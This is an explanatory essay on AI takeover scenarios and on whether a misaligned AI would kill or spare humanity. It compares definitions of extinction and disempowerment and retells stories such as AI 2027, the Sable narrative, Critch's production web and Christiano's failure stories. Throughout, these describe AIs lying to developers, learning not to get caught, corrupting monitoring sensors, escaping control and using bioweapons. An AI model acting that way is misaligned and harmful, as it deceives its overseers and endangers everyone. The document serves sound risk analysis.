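# Extinction or permanent disempowerment: how AI takeover stories end, and whether a misaligned AI would spare humanity

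## The three endings and where their borders lie

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over Earth's civilisation, against human wishes. An AI is misaligned when its goals go seriously against what its developers intended. Much of the writing on the subject consists of step-by-step stories about how a future system might seize control and what happens to people afterwards. In some, every human dies, while in others people survive, in misery or in comfort, but never again decide where civilisation goes.

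Small failures of alignment do not amount to a takeover. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call an AI aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want, and a system could fall short of that without threatening anybody. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "takeover" to mean that AIs go "egregiously" against their developers' intentions, are not controlled by any other group of humans, and seize effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. This definition excludes a coup by generals with an obedient AI, a world where AIs bought their power from humans in deals that they largely kept, and a world where computer emulations of human minds hold an appreciable share of the power.

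People could also lose control without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might replace human labour and thinking bit by bit in the economy, culture and the state, weakening the influence people have through means such as voting and consumer choice. This falls outside the definition of a takeover, though it could have the same outcome.

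Researchers write takeover stories to make an abstract risk concrete. The philosopher Toby Ord tells one in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a book extract in the magazine Nautilus. Ord grants that nobody can know exactly how an AI would take over, and presents the story as "a lower bound for what is possible". The AI hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more machines, steals money, and pays, blackmails or persuades people to act for it. Human criminals have already done all of this. The AI might then improve its own intelligence, develop new weapons or manipulate world leaders. *The AI takeover* (2025), a blog essay, treats such accounts as a genre and considers the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, a fine recent example. It warns against reading these stories as firm predictions. The essay's first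 paragraph includes two endings, one in which the AI eliminates people as a waste of resources and one in which it keeps them amused in city-sized playpens.

How an AI takes over and what it then does with people are separate questions. The usual argument that a misaligned AI would seek power, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, is that money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. We can't infer from this what would happen to people once they could no longer interfere, because that depends on what the AI wants power for. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a transition after which humans have no say in what happens and more than one scenario is possible. But how the AI takes over can determine part of the ending. In one branch of Ord's story, the AI has the humans under its control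 use weapons of mass destruction to cripple everybody else.

Extinction means that every human dies as a result of the takeover. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but can never regain control over their collective future. Comfortable disempowerment is permanent disempowerment in which people live well. Usage elsewhere varies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reserves "strict" loss of control for permanent events that end in human extinction, and "bounded" loss of control for events that people could still contain at great cost. Neither term covers a world in which humans survive permanently under AI rule.

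### Three levels, and the idea of existential catastrophe

Vladimir Nesov's *Levels of Doom* sorts possible futures into three levels: eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. Eutopia is a good future in which humans keep their standing. Biological humans must have the resources and freedom to become transhuman beings themselves, under their own direction, "with no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run", and those who prefer to stay ordinary humans must have reasonable resources to do so. A future is not eutopia if the AIs let a few former humans grow into grander but purely ornamental roles, forbid people to run their minds on faster hardware, or let them die unwillingly of old age. Even a very comfortable world counts as disempowerment if it puts a ceiling on human relevance.

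Nesov separates the levels because people talk past one another when they merge them. "Doom" can mean disempowerment or extinction. Many people feel they have little power now and are fine, so they see little difference between disempowerment and eutopia. A rebuttal aimed at one level also may not apply to another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, frames the case around extinction. Even if a critic showed that AIs would probably care about humanity just enough to preserve it in some form, Nesov thinks many of Yudkowsky's arguments would still hold and would point to disempowerment or worse. The reverse confusion occurs when someone who fears extinction retreats under pressure to the broader claim that humanity might lose its future, which a listener can accept without accepting any risk of death.

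An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The size of that future depends on the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, but *The precipice* (2020), Ord's book on existential risk, puts the loss at only about one part in five billion a year. Whoever holds power on Earth over the coming centuries could therefore still reach nearly all of the endowment.

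The main accounts of existential catastrophe classify extinction clearly but comfortable disempowerment less clearly. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted the dangers into types including "bangs", "shrieks" and "whimpers". In Moore's (2016) summary, an AI that destroys humanity outright is a bang, and a badly designed superintelligence that rules over an unhappy humanity for ever is a shriek. A happy humanity under the same rule fits neither description well. It may be closer to a whimper, which Moore describes as a collision with long-term limits on human expansion or on what it means to be human.

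Ord divides existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives but in "a terrible form, with little or no value". Permanent disempowerment would have to be a dystopia. That label fits if people live in squalor under AI rule. If they live in comfort, their days may be pleasant, so the label fits only if the size of their loss is what makes the outcome terrible. Ord seems willing to accept that, as the Nautilus extract lists *Brave New World* and the disempowerment in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* among the ways that attempts at utopia can go terribly wrong.

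Extinction fits awkwardly into a definition of existential catastrophe based on value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) rejects the plain definition "extinction of the human species" for two reasons. Humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe. And the loss of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster, from an impartial point of view, if successors with the same morally important properties carry on. Greaves's improved version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Under that definition, a sentient AI that killed every human would not cause an extinction. Greaves adds that even a non-sentient AI might kill everyone without causing an existential catastrophe, if it went on to create large numbers of other beings who lived well. Few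 takeover stories end that way, but the possibility shows that everyone could die without the future losing most of its value.

### What people lose when they lose power

Disempowerment is vaguer than death, and the most careful attempt to define it is *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales. Bales distinguishes two notions of power. Power over people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. It need not harm them. A decent basketball coach, for example, has power over the players with their consent and for their good. Power to do things is the ability to act in a broad range of ways. From these two notions, Bales derives three ways in which humans could be disempowered.

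- Domination: AIs hold illegitimate power over people. On one reading it is enough that the AIs could control people if they wished, even if they never do.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friendships and some meaning in it.
- Disenfranchisement: humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation, whether through democracy, through the whims of a single dictator or by any other human process.

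Permanent disempowerment corresponds to disenfranchisement that never ends. Comfortable disempowerment is disenfranchisement without incapacitation. It may also involve domination, depending on how one defines the term, because AIs that hold all the power could presumably interfere with people's pleasant lives at any time.

In Bales's most instructive example, a borderline case, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. This might happen because the AIs have some minimal concern for people, or through deterrence, if humans held weapons so destructive, and so safe from a first strike, that Earth was not worth fighting for. Humans in this world govern themselves but have no say in almost everything else that Earth's civilisation becomes. Bales calls them largely disenfranchised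 but leaves open whether they are "disempowered", arguing that the answer depends partly on how bad the situation is. Under Nesov's test, this world falls short of eutopia, at least if the AIs keep humans from ever growing beyond their planet, because that is a hard ceiling.

Extinction usually entails disenfranchisement, because the dead do not influence civilisation. Bales notes an exception in which humans leave behind a plan that AIs carry out in their absence. Disenfranchisement also makes extinction more likely. While humans make the big decisions, many of the people who make them care whether humanity continues, and disenfranchisement removes that safeguard. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that losing control of the future to far more intelligent agents could endanger human survival. Extinction may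 therefore still follow in a story that ends with people alive but powerless.

None of this makes radical disempowerment likely. Bales argues that its extreme forms require AIs with "broadly-scoped goals", which cover long periods and large scales, and considers the existing arguments for expecting such AIs speculative. An AI whose goal is to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute, for example, would gain little from controlling the galaxy.

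### Why disempowerment could be permanent

Extinction is plainly permanent, but the claim that disempowerment would be permanent needs an argument, because human regimes have tended not to last. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis on the website of the research organisation Forethought, cites Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which fell after twelve years, among other examples. It gives four main reasons why states fail to last: foreign powers intervene, leaders grow old and die, new technologies favour new values, and insiders rebel or let others rebel. Advanced AI could remove all four. A world government would have no foreign rivals, software does not age, a sufficiently dominant power would have little to fear from a new invention in other hands, and an automated army would not mutiny if its goals matched those of its commanders.

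The positive part of the argument has three steps, the first of which concerns memory. A computer can store many copies of the same data, and the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially as their number grows. Calculations can be protected in a similar way by splitting the work into parts, running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. If a calculation takes *w* operations, the protected version takes a number proportional to *w* log *w*, which remains feasible even when *w* is enormous. With copies spread across the Earth, and later across space, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase the record of a regime's purpose.

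The second step concerns whether the AIs will keep acting on what they store, which even perfect storage does not guarantee. An AI has to learn in order to act well, and learning might change its goals. A regime that feared this could frequently reset its AIs to a tested state. For hard decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original system, brief them differently and take a majority vote. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or halt all change.

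The third step is defence. A regime with uncontested economic and military dominance could maintain enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. The remaining threats are mostly beyond anyone's control: alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, and physical upheavals on the scale of the universe. *AGI and Lock-in* argues with particular confidence that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth. It also says that, leaving aliens aside, a trillion years of stability is more likely than not to be possible.

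These conclusions are about institutions that people might set up with loyal AI, and *AGI and Lock-in* explicitly leaves aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Extending them to a takeover is fairly natural, though, and in one respect the takeover case is easier. *AGI and Lock-in* treats the second step, preventing drift, as the least certain. But human disempowerment can be permanent even if the AIs' goals keep drifting, as long as people never regain power. That depends mostly on defence against challengers, which is one of the parts *AGI and Lock-in* treats as solid. However, AIs whose goals drift might one day choose to hand power back, so calling these endings "permanent" is always a forecast. Greaves makes a related point that somebody judging a totalitarian regime soon after its victory could not know for certain that it would last.

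### Hard cases at the border of extinction

Whether everyone has died depends on definitions if the survivors might be computer programs or people whose minds have been remade, so Greenblatt defines both death and extinction. Death includes ordinary death and any change without informed consent that the person would consider about as bad as death, or that effectively turns them into somebody extremely different. Extinction means that every human in this universe is dead in that sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It excludes cases where people could have persisted but make an informed choice to cease, or to change themselves into something very unlike humans. A cruder test is whether any living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. This is close to the first definition that Greaves considers and rejects, and it often gives a different result from Greenblatt's.

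Uploading means scanning a brain and running the person as a computer program. If everyone agrees to it and no biological human remains, nobody has died and humanity is not extinct under Greenblatt's definition, but humanity is extinct under the species test. If the AI uploads people without asking, Greenblatt's definition counts a person as dead only if they would object on reflection, and that objection may rest entirely on what the AI does to the upload afterwards. Two people could therefore go through the same scan, and one could count as dead because the AI later treated their upload badly. This is strange as an account of death, but it makes more sense as a way of counting the people for whom things went about as badly as dying.

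Suppose instead that the AI scans every brain, lets the bodies die, and stores the scans without running them. Greenblatt describes an upload as a digitised and emulated brain, so a scan that nobody runs would not count as one. The natural extension is to ask again what the person would accept. Many people might accept a century in storage if a good life followed, but regard endless storage as death. This makes the 300-year limit hard to apply, because if the AI first runs the scans in year 400, whether humanity was extinct in year 300 depends on whether storage counts as death. The case is less far-fetched than it sounds, since the error correction that could preserve an AI's goals for millions of years could preserve a scan for as long.

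Greenblatt's one explicit example of a lethal change, which he calls unlikely, is an AI rewiring everyone's brain to make them highly approve of it. If this happened to all of humanity, it would count as extinction even though billions of people were still alive. By the species test, nobody would have died, and since the rewired people would presumably say they were content, an observer might classify the outcome as comfortable disempowerment. Milder changes are even harder to classify. Bales mentions AIs that steer civilisation indirectly by shaping human beliefs and preferences. He does not class this as disenfranchisement, though it raises similar worries. At some point between persuasion and surgery a person becomes somebody else, and the criterion "extremely different" identifies that point only roughly.

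A commenter on Nesov's essay recalls another case from a series of online polls, in which everyone now alive gets a happy life and dies of old age, but no more babies are born. If the AI imposes this, the takeover causes the last human to die well within Greenblatt's 300-year limit, so it counts as extinction under both Greenblatt's definition and the species test, although the AI has killed nobody. If people instead freely choose to have no children, knowing what it means, Greenblatt's exception for informed choice seems to apply. If the AI bans births but also extends lives to 400 years, humanity outlasts the limit, and the ban no longer causes extinction in Greenblatt's sense. The cutoff is a practical way to tie deaths to the takeover, but any cutoff will miss a slow enough decline.

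In the last case, an AI kills everyone, keeps humanity's libraries and genetic records, and uses them to make new humans a thousand years later. Greenblatt does not count later humans who are not really "downstream" of people now living, so on that definition the new population does not undo the extinction. On the species test it does, because humans are alive again. "Downstream" therefore has to mean more than causally linked. A program run from a scan of a woman's brain plausibly continues her life, but she is still dead if all that exists is a child grown from her stored DNA, even though the child is causally linked to her too.

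## Stories in which everyone dies

An AI might kill people to take over, because they could still switch it off or build a rival. It might kill them after it has taken over, because they are in its way. Or people might die because an automated economy uses up what they need to live, without anyone deciding to kill them. These cases rest on different assumptions about what AIs want. An AI that kills only to take over has no reason to keep killing once it is safe, so a story in which a perfectly secure AI exterminates humanity needs another motive.

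### A secure AI that kills anyway

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain whose AIs automate AI research. In the "race" ending, one of two, OpenBrain finds evidence that its AI has been lying but continues anyway. By the end of 2027, its newest system, Agent-5, is misaligned and widely trusted. Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it gathers influence through the existing political system instead. *AI 2027* describes this as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

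The killing comes two and a half years later. In the meantime Agent-5 runs a booming economy, and robot factories spread through special economic zones. In 2029 a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. The two governments believe Consensus-1 wants both countries to flourish, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. Life is good for most people. Doctors can cure most diseases, poverty has ended, and people whose work no longer matters live on a luxurious basic income. Everyone knows the AIs could overpower them at any moment. If this lasted, it would be comfortable disempowerment.

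By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into the areas where people live, and builds around the people there for about three months. Then it finds them "too much of an impediment" and uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. By 2035 datacentres and laboratories cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves, sit in something like offices all day and approve of everything they see on their screens.

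Those creatures are the best clue to what the AI wants. The story gives it no single goal, though it evidently values research and expansion into space. The creatures are said to satisfy some of the drives of Agent-4, Agent-5's predecessor. An AI that people trained by rewarding it with their approval might plausibly end up wanting approval from something human-like without caring about humans. Creatures bred to approve of everything would supply that approval more reliably than real people do.

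Consensus-1 has no rival and has captured governments and the media, so its power is about as secure as power can be. In a discussion of his notes on takeover deaths, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research remarks that killing people at the end of this story made almost no difference to the AI's prospects of taking over. He thinks killing them earlier would not have helped either, because it would have made events less predictable and invited a stronger response, when the AI could simply keep building up power. Parts of *AI 2027* suggest otherwise. It explains the AI's long wait by its concern to succeed reliably, as if the killing were the final move of the takeover, and in the short version on the *AI 2027* site, the AI strikes once it has enough robots. But having enough robots only explains why the AI no longer needs people, not why it kills them. The only reason *AI 2027* gives for the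 killing is that people were in the way.

Killing everyone gains the AI some land and some time. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month. For the story to end this way, the AI must value living humans less than the time it would save. An AI that was merely cautious would also have built around people for three months, so those months don't show that it cared about them.

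The story also needs an AI that prefers killing people to moving them aside. Consensus-1 could have resettled everyone in a small part of the planet. It could even have run its stored brain scans as uploads, using very little of its computing power. If it does revive people one day, whether the story ends in extinction depends on how extinction is defined. "AI 2027" seems to count the ending as extinction, since it calls the scans and genomes the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era".

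### Whether people could defend themselves

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, doubts in *My response to AI 2027* that the attack would work. He leaves aside whether AI will advance so fast and argues that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, along with mind uploading. People with medicine that good should also have cleaner indoor air, quick detection of unknown diseases and far stronger immune protection. Buterin estimates that even fairly modest versions of these measures could together cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of ten to twenty. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with filters and sensors. He makes similar arguments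 about hacking and mass persuasion, and would protect people from persuasion by giving them AIs that are loyal to them personally.

Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a strong position. He does not predict a human victory, and says that a biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous and that his measures would not stop every weapon in the scenario. He says his argument also depends on Consensus-1 not controlling all the world's local security forces, not being able to disable their defences all at once, and not dominating public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

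Those conditions fail in the story as written. In the discussion thread *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) points out that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so humanity has no second-strongest AI on its side. Abram Demski adds that all the new defensive technology would have to come from AIs, the best of which belong to a single coalition. They could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce it badly. Tom Davidson is more hopeful. If OpenBrain's staff asked human experts for a separate list of promising defences, a good idea that the AI had left out would count as evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubts that enough people would ever agree on what the omission meant. He concedes that real events would probably be messier, perhaps a war instead of one clean strike, and says the authors were under pressure to keep the story short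 and simple.

The outcome depends mainly on whether any capable AI is on humanity's side in 2030. If one is, Buterin's objection is strong, and Greenblatt's remark makes it stronger. An AI that would gain only a little land and time has little reason to start a war it might partly lose. However, people who can fight back are also more of a threat, so an AI might want to get rid of them. If no capable AI is on humanity's side, people can't deter the ruling AI, and whether they live depends on what it wants.

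### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's middle part is a story about Sable, an AI trained by a company called Galvanic. SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells the story chapter by chapter. People in the story die for two quite different reasons.

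The first deaths come while Sable is still weak. It has escaped from Galvanic's control, but it cannot yet make itself smarter without risking a change in its own goals, and it relies on infrastructure that humans run. It mainly worries that another laboratory will build a competing AI. Sable therefore wants to weaken human control while keeping the infrastructure working, so it causes a pandemic in which it can choose whom to save. After six months, a tenth of the world's population is dead. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and robots take over the jobs of the dead.

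Sable kills people here in order to win. Its position is precarious and the pandemic improves it a great deal, so almost any ambitious goal would give it a reason to act this way, provided that it values the goal above the lives it takes. Even an AI that cared about people to some extent might do the same if it thought its survival was at stake. But this motive wouldn't lead Sable to kill everyone, because it needs some of the survivors.

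That changes three years after Sable leaves the laboratory. It now understands itself well enough to rewrite itself without losing its preferences, and it quickly becomes a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It then develops microscopic machines that can copy themselves perhaps once an hour, and it no longer needs people or anything they built. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining humans deliberately, but they say it might not need to. It keeps building fusion reactors until the main limit on growth is getting rid of their heat, and it lets the oceans boil as coolant. Anyone who survived that would die when solar collectors destroyed the crops, or when a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors around the Sun that capture most of its light, blocked the sunlight.

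MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) explains why an AI might kill everyone but doesn't tell a story about it. People depend on air, water, food and sunlight, and an AI could put all of these to other uses. People might also build a second superintelligence with different goals, so an AI that could easily remove them probably would. Even an AI with nothing to fear might make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through the heat and waste from its industrial expansion, as AI-run factories, mines and power plants grew rapidly after a takeover. Fear of a rival explains Sable's pandemic, but it explains much less once Sable is a superintelligence and the few people left are in no condition to build anything. The other reasons apply however strong the AI becomes.

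None of these stories involves malice. MIRI compares humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without a thought. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts the book's comparison to orangutans, whose forests people clear for the land even though most people wish orangutans well. The crabgrass comparison better fits an indifferent AI, one that gives human survival no weight. Orangutans have lost most of their forest, but some are still alive, partly because a few humans work to protect them.

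On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario is not a prediction. They argue that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it when many paths lead to the same place. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they rest their case on the arguments in the first part of the book rather than on the story. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events, when the story could have jumped from Sable's first night straight to superintelligence.

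Everyone dies in that alternative too, even though it has no pandemic. The book's case for extinction rests on what a superintelligence would do once nobody could threaten it, not on its needing to kill people in order to win. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the ending as a best guess at what is physically possible, which seems fair. An AI with such technology could boil the oceans, but whether it would do so while people were still alive depends on its goals.

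The book deliberately leaves Sable's ultimate goal vague because the argument is meant to work for almost any goal that meets two conditions. The AI must want something that more matter and energy would always help with, and it must not care about people in a way that would restrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second condition in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, answering "Not in the way that matters." They mostly expect that AIs won't come to care about free people getting what they want. If one did, they expect its other preferences to distort that concern. It might, for example, edit humans to suit its taste, or digitise everyone and leave them in a simulated world where the first person to master the environment becomes permanent dictator.

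These futures are awful, but in several of them people are still alive. If the argument about distorted care succeeds, it shows that a little care would rarely lead to a good future for humanity, which is a weaker conclusion than extinction. To reach extinction, the authors need the stronger claim that the AI would not care at all, or that its care would lose out to other uses of the same resources. They hold something close to this, and say they don't expect an AI to care even slightly in the first place.

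Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no reason of any kind to keep people alive would kill everyone, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion, but he disagrees about how often an AI would have no such reason. Critics of the book tend to dispute earlier steps in its argument. The Lawfare reviewer calls its thesis unproven and names three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Even answers as pessimistic as Yudkowsky's to all three would not settle whether the victorious AI would leave anyone alive.

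### Deaths that nobody chooses

Unlike the stories of Sable and Consensus-1, one told by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has no single agent that could have let people live. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), competing firms start selling software that can do a manager's job. Companies that adopt it work faster than their rivals, so nearly all adopt it. Before long the most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities are trading largely with one another. Critch calls the result a "production web", which could keep running with no input from anyone outside it. The human staff retire on generous terms, and goods become cheap and plentiful.

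Each company roughly maximises production in its own industry, though its true objectives are an opaque product of training. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Nobody can make a legal case against them, because competition law measures harm by consumer welfare, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The companies then no longer have a reason to please anybody. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run out, because machines don't need them.

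Critch tells the story several times, changing the details but not the ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, and the stricter countries give way. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to run its course no matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Aligning or shutting down a single company's AI might therefore not change the outcome. Critch would like both less competitive pressure and AIs with strong preferences against human extinction.

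*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans, and sorts them by who, if anyone, intended to kill. In its scenario of "unintentional omnicide", robots win legal rights and enter the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They soon do most of the world's producing and buying, and humans become a small minority of consumers and voters. In region after region, solar panels on farmland earn more than crops do. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and the machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining humans have starved or died of other side effects, such as pollution. The death of most humans is not strictly extinction. The machines also kill the violent protesters intentionally, although those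 killings don't cause the famine.

In these stories the AIs want ordinary things, such as output and sales. They gain from the land and water, not from the deaths themselves. By the time people die, humans can no longer control the AIs as a group, but no individual company is secure, because each has to keep up with the others. The assumption about motives is more demanding than it looks, even though nobody in the stories hates humans or plans to be rid of them.

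An automated company that actually serves its shareholders can be as efficient as its competitors and trade in the same network, but it will not let its owners suffocate. If enough companies are like this, people have an income and can outbid the solar farms for fields and water. Competition alone therefore does not kill everyone. Either the companies must also be misaligned, as in Critch's story, or people must have lost their property, as nearly everyone has in Critch and Tsimerman's, where only a tiny fraction of humans still own robots.

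The stories also depend on the AIs being unable to act together. Consensus-1 could have chosen to spare humanity, whereas a company in the production web that set land aside for people would bear the cost alone. How serious this is depends on the size of the cost. Greenblatt lists competition between AIs among the reasons slight care might not save anyone, but only where keeping people alive would take a substantial share of an individual AI's resources. Food for eight billion people would be a small expense for an economy that covered the planet, and a few rich companies might well pay for it. Keeping the air breathable is harder because no single company can protect the atmosphere. It would have to house people in sealed shelters or get the other companies to agree to stop damaging the air.

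Whether the production web is an AI takeover is debatable. The companies gain power by selling people things they want, and Greenblatt would not call that a takeover if the companies largely kept their side of the deals. They may do so until the end, or they may be supplying cheap goods only to keep people quiet. In the second case, the story describes a takeover that lasts decades, during which people seem to be prospering.

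Critch and Tsimerman also describe an omnicide by AIs that do intend to kill. After a war, the victorious AIs give the surviving humans pleasant and entertaining lives, and many people fall in love with AI companions. Meanwhile, the AIs build an economy out of sight that needs no humans. When it is ready, they harvest the biosphere, including people, for fuel and building materials. Critch and Tsimerman class this as intentional, although the AIs want the carbon and have no interest in the deaths. A superintelligence that boiled the oceans would also know that it was killing people. In both cases, a ruler that cared slightly about humans could have spared them. The production web has no ruler, so people would survive only if enough of the companies cared about them and could hold one another to an agreement.

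## Stories in which some people survive without power

An AI that cares slightly about people might spare whoever is left once it has won, but it could kill most of humanity first. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) tells a story with this ending in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*. He calls it his worst nightmare, not a prediction. A fictional company, OpenEye, trains an AI called U3, which secretly takes control of the company's datacentres in March 2026. Other AIs are catching up, some of them loyal to their makers, so U3 decides it can't wait for people to hand it their armies and industries. It tricks the United States and China into a war, then releases engineered pathogens around the world.

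By January 2027 only 3% of the world's population is alive, or roughly 240 million people. Many of them have found ways to filter their air but are starving. U3's human soldiers search the attics of ghost towns and take away anyone they find. The soldiers say that other AIs with colder goals would have done the same, which Clymer describes as a partial truth. Industry recovers under U3's direction, and by 2031 robots outnumber human workers.

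U3 could now kill everyone who remains, but it still has "a grain of morality", which is enough for it to spend the few resources needed to keep people alive and happy. It builds large glass domes to protect them from the poisoned biosphere and quickly rising temperatures. The survivors tend gardens and work alongside charming robot servants. Some learn to laugh and dance again. Others lie awake going over the days before the disaster, looking for what might have prevented it. The survivors see rockets leaving but will never know what they are for.

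This ending requires U3 to care enough about human life to spare some people when that takes little sacrifice, but not enough to risk losing. Clymer mentions that U3 would have preferred a less violent path to power but chose the surest one. Greenblatt expects much the same pattern. He thinks a tiny motivation to keep people alive could protect them from an AI's industrial expansion, but would probably do little to reduce deaths in the takeover itself. It might not protect their surroundings either, since an AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, much like the domes in Clymer's story.

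Consensus-1, the AI in *AI 2027*, was about as secure as U3 when it killed everyone, so the two endings differ because of this one assumption about motives. Clymer does little to explain it. U3 starts with an ethical character learned from human writing. Training shifts this character towards seeking reward, and U3's private reflection on what it means to be ethical then changes its values beyond recognition. Part of the original character might survive, but there is no particular reason to expect that, or to expect the surviving part to be the one that cares whether people live.

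### Stories that stop when control is lost

Some of the best-known takeover stories explain in detail how people lose control but hardly mention what happens to them next. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a slow failure and a sudden one. The slow failure begins because machine learning is best at goals that people can easily measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, so automated police forces eventually hide their failures and suppress complaints. Investors who want to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have. People get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

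In Christiano's slow story, humans eventually lose any real ability to influence where society is going. He doesn't say whether they go on living. He ends the story by remarking that by the time "we" spread through the stars, our current values will be one fairly weak force among many. This suggests that somebody survives, but "we" could mean living people or just a civilisation that began on Earth.

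In Christiano's sudden failure, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well as long as good behaviour is the best way to get it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of automation failures, and the systems stop cooperating. Christiano expects "lots of obvious destruction", after which people can't get rid of the systems that remain. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. He doesn't give a death toll for either version or describe life afterwards.

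An article in Vox took the slow failure to mean human irrelevance, not extinction. A commenter on *What failure looks like* objected that Christiano's wording obscures the role of robot armies. In the commenter's view, AIs with bad goals end up controlling military force that humanity can't overcome, and they might then kill people or scan their brains for information. Christiano agreed that he had understated the destruction, and that the line about the stars was especially misleading. He expects a robot takeover to follow fairly soon after the slow failure. A violent end is therefore more likely in his story than the original text suggests, but it's still unclear whether anyone survives.

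Christiano comes closer to an answer in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). AIs run factories, investment and defence in ways that people can no longer follow, so people judge the AIs by results. To catch cheating, they keep adding cameras, sensors and audits. The AIs learn to make sure that nobody reports a problem. For a long time the easiest way to do this is to prevent problems, but eventually the AIs corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the datacentres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill any humans who try to intervene. People end up "either dead or totally disempowered", and Christiano doesn't say which.

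Christiano thinks the AIs' motive leaves open whether people survive. The AIs want the records to look good, and once they control the records, people matter only if they might interfere. An AI could prevent interference by killing people or by locking them out. Christiano also considers a variant in which the AI has some arbitrary goal and has behaved well only to gain power. That AI has to stop people from reclaiming the resources it controls, which it could do in either way.

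Holden Karnofsky considers both extinction and permanent disempowerment in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. His story begins with customer-service AIs that sometimes misbehave. Companies train the misbehaviour away, as far as anyone can tell, but as AIs become more capable, the same kind of training teaches them not to get caught. Eventually AIs run companies and then whole countries, sometimes through humans whom they bribe or threaten. They send spaceships across the galaxy, generally without any humans on board. Karnofsky says that the AIs may kill people because they are a nuisance, or even by accident, as humans have wiped out many species without malice, or that everyone may live under AI control "with no way out".

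He doesn't know what the AIs would do with their power, but he has three guesses, which differ in what they imply for survivors. If AIs want digital records of human approval, because training rewarded them with those, they can produce the records without any humans. If they compete with one another for power and territory, they gain nothing from people who have neither. If they have a jumble of values loosely related to their training, one of those values could concern people.

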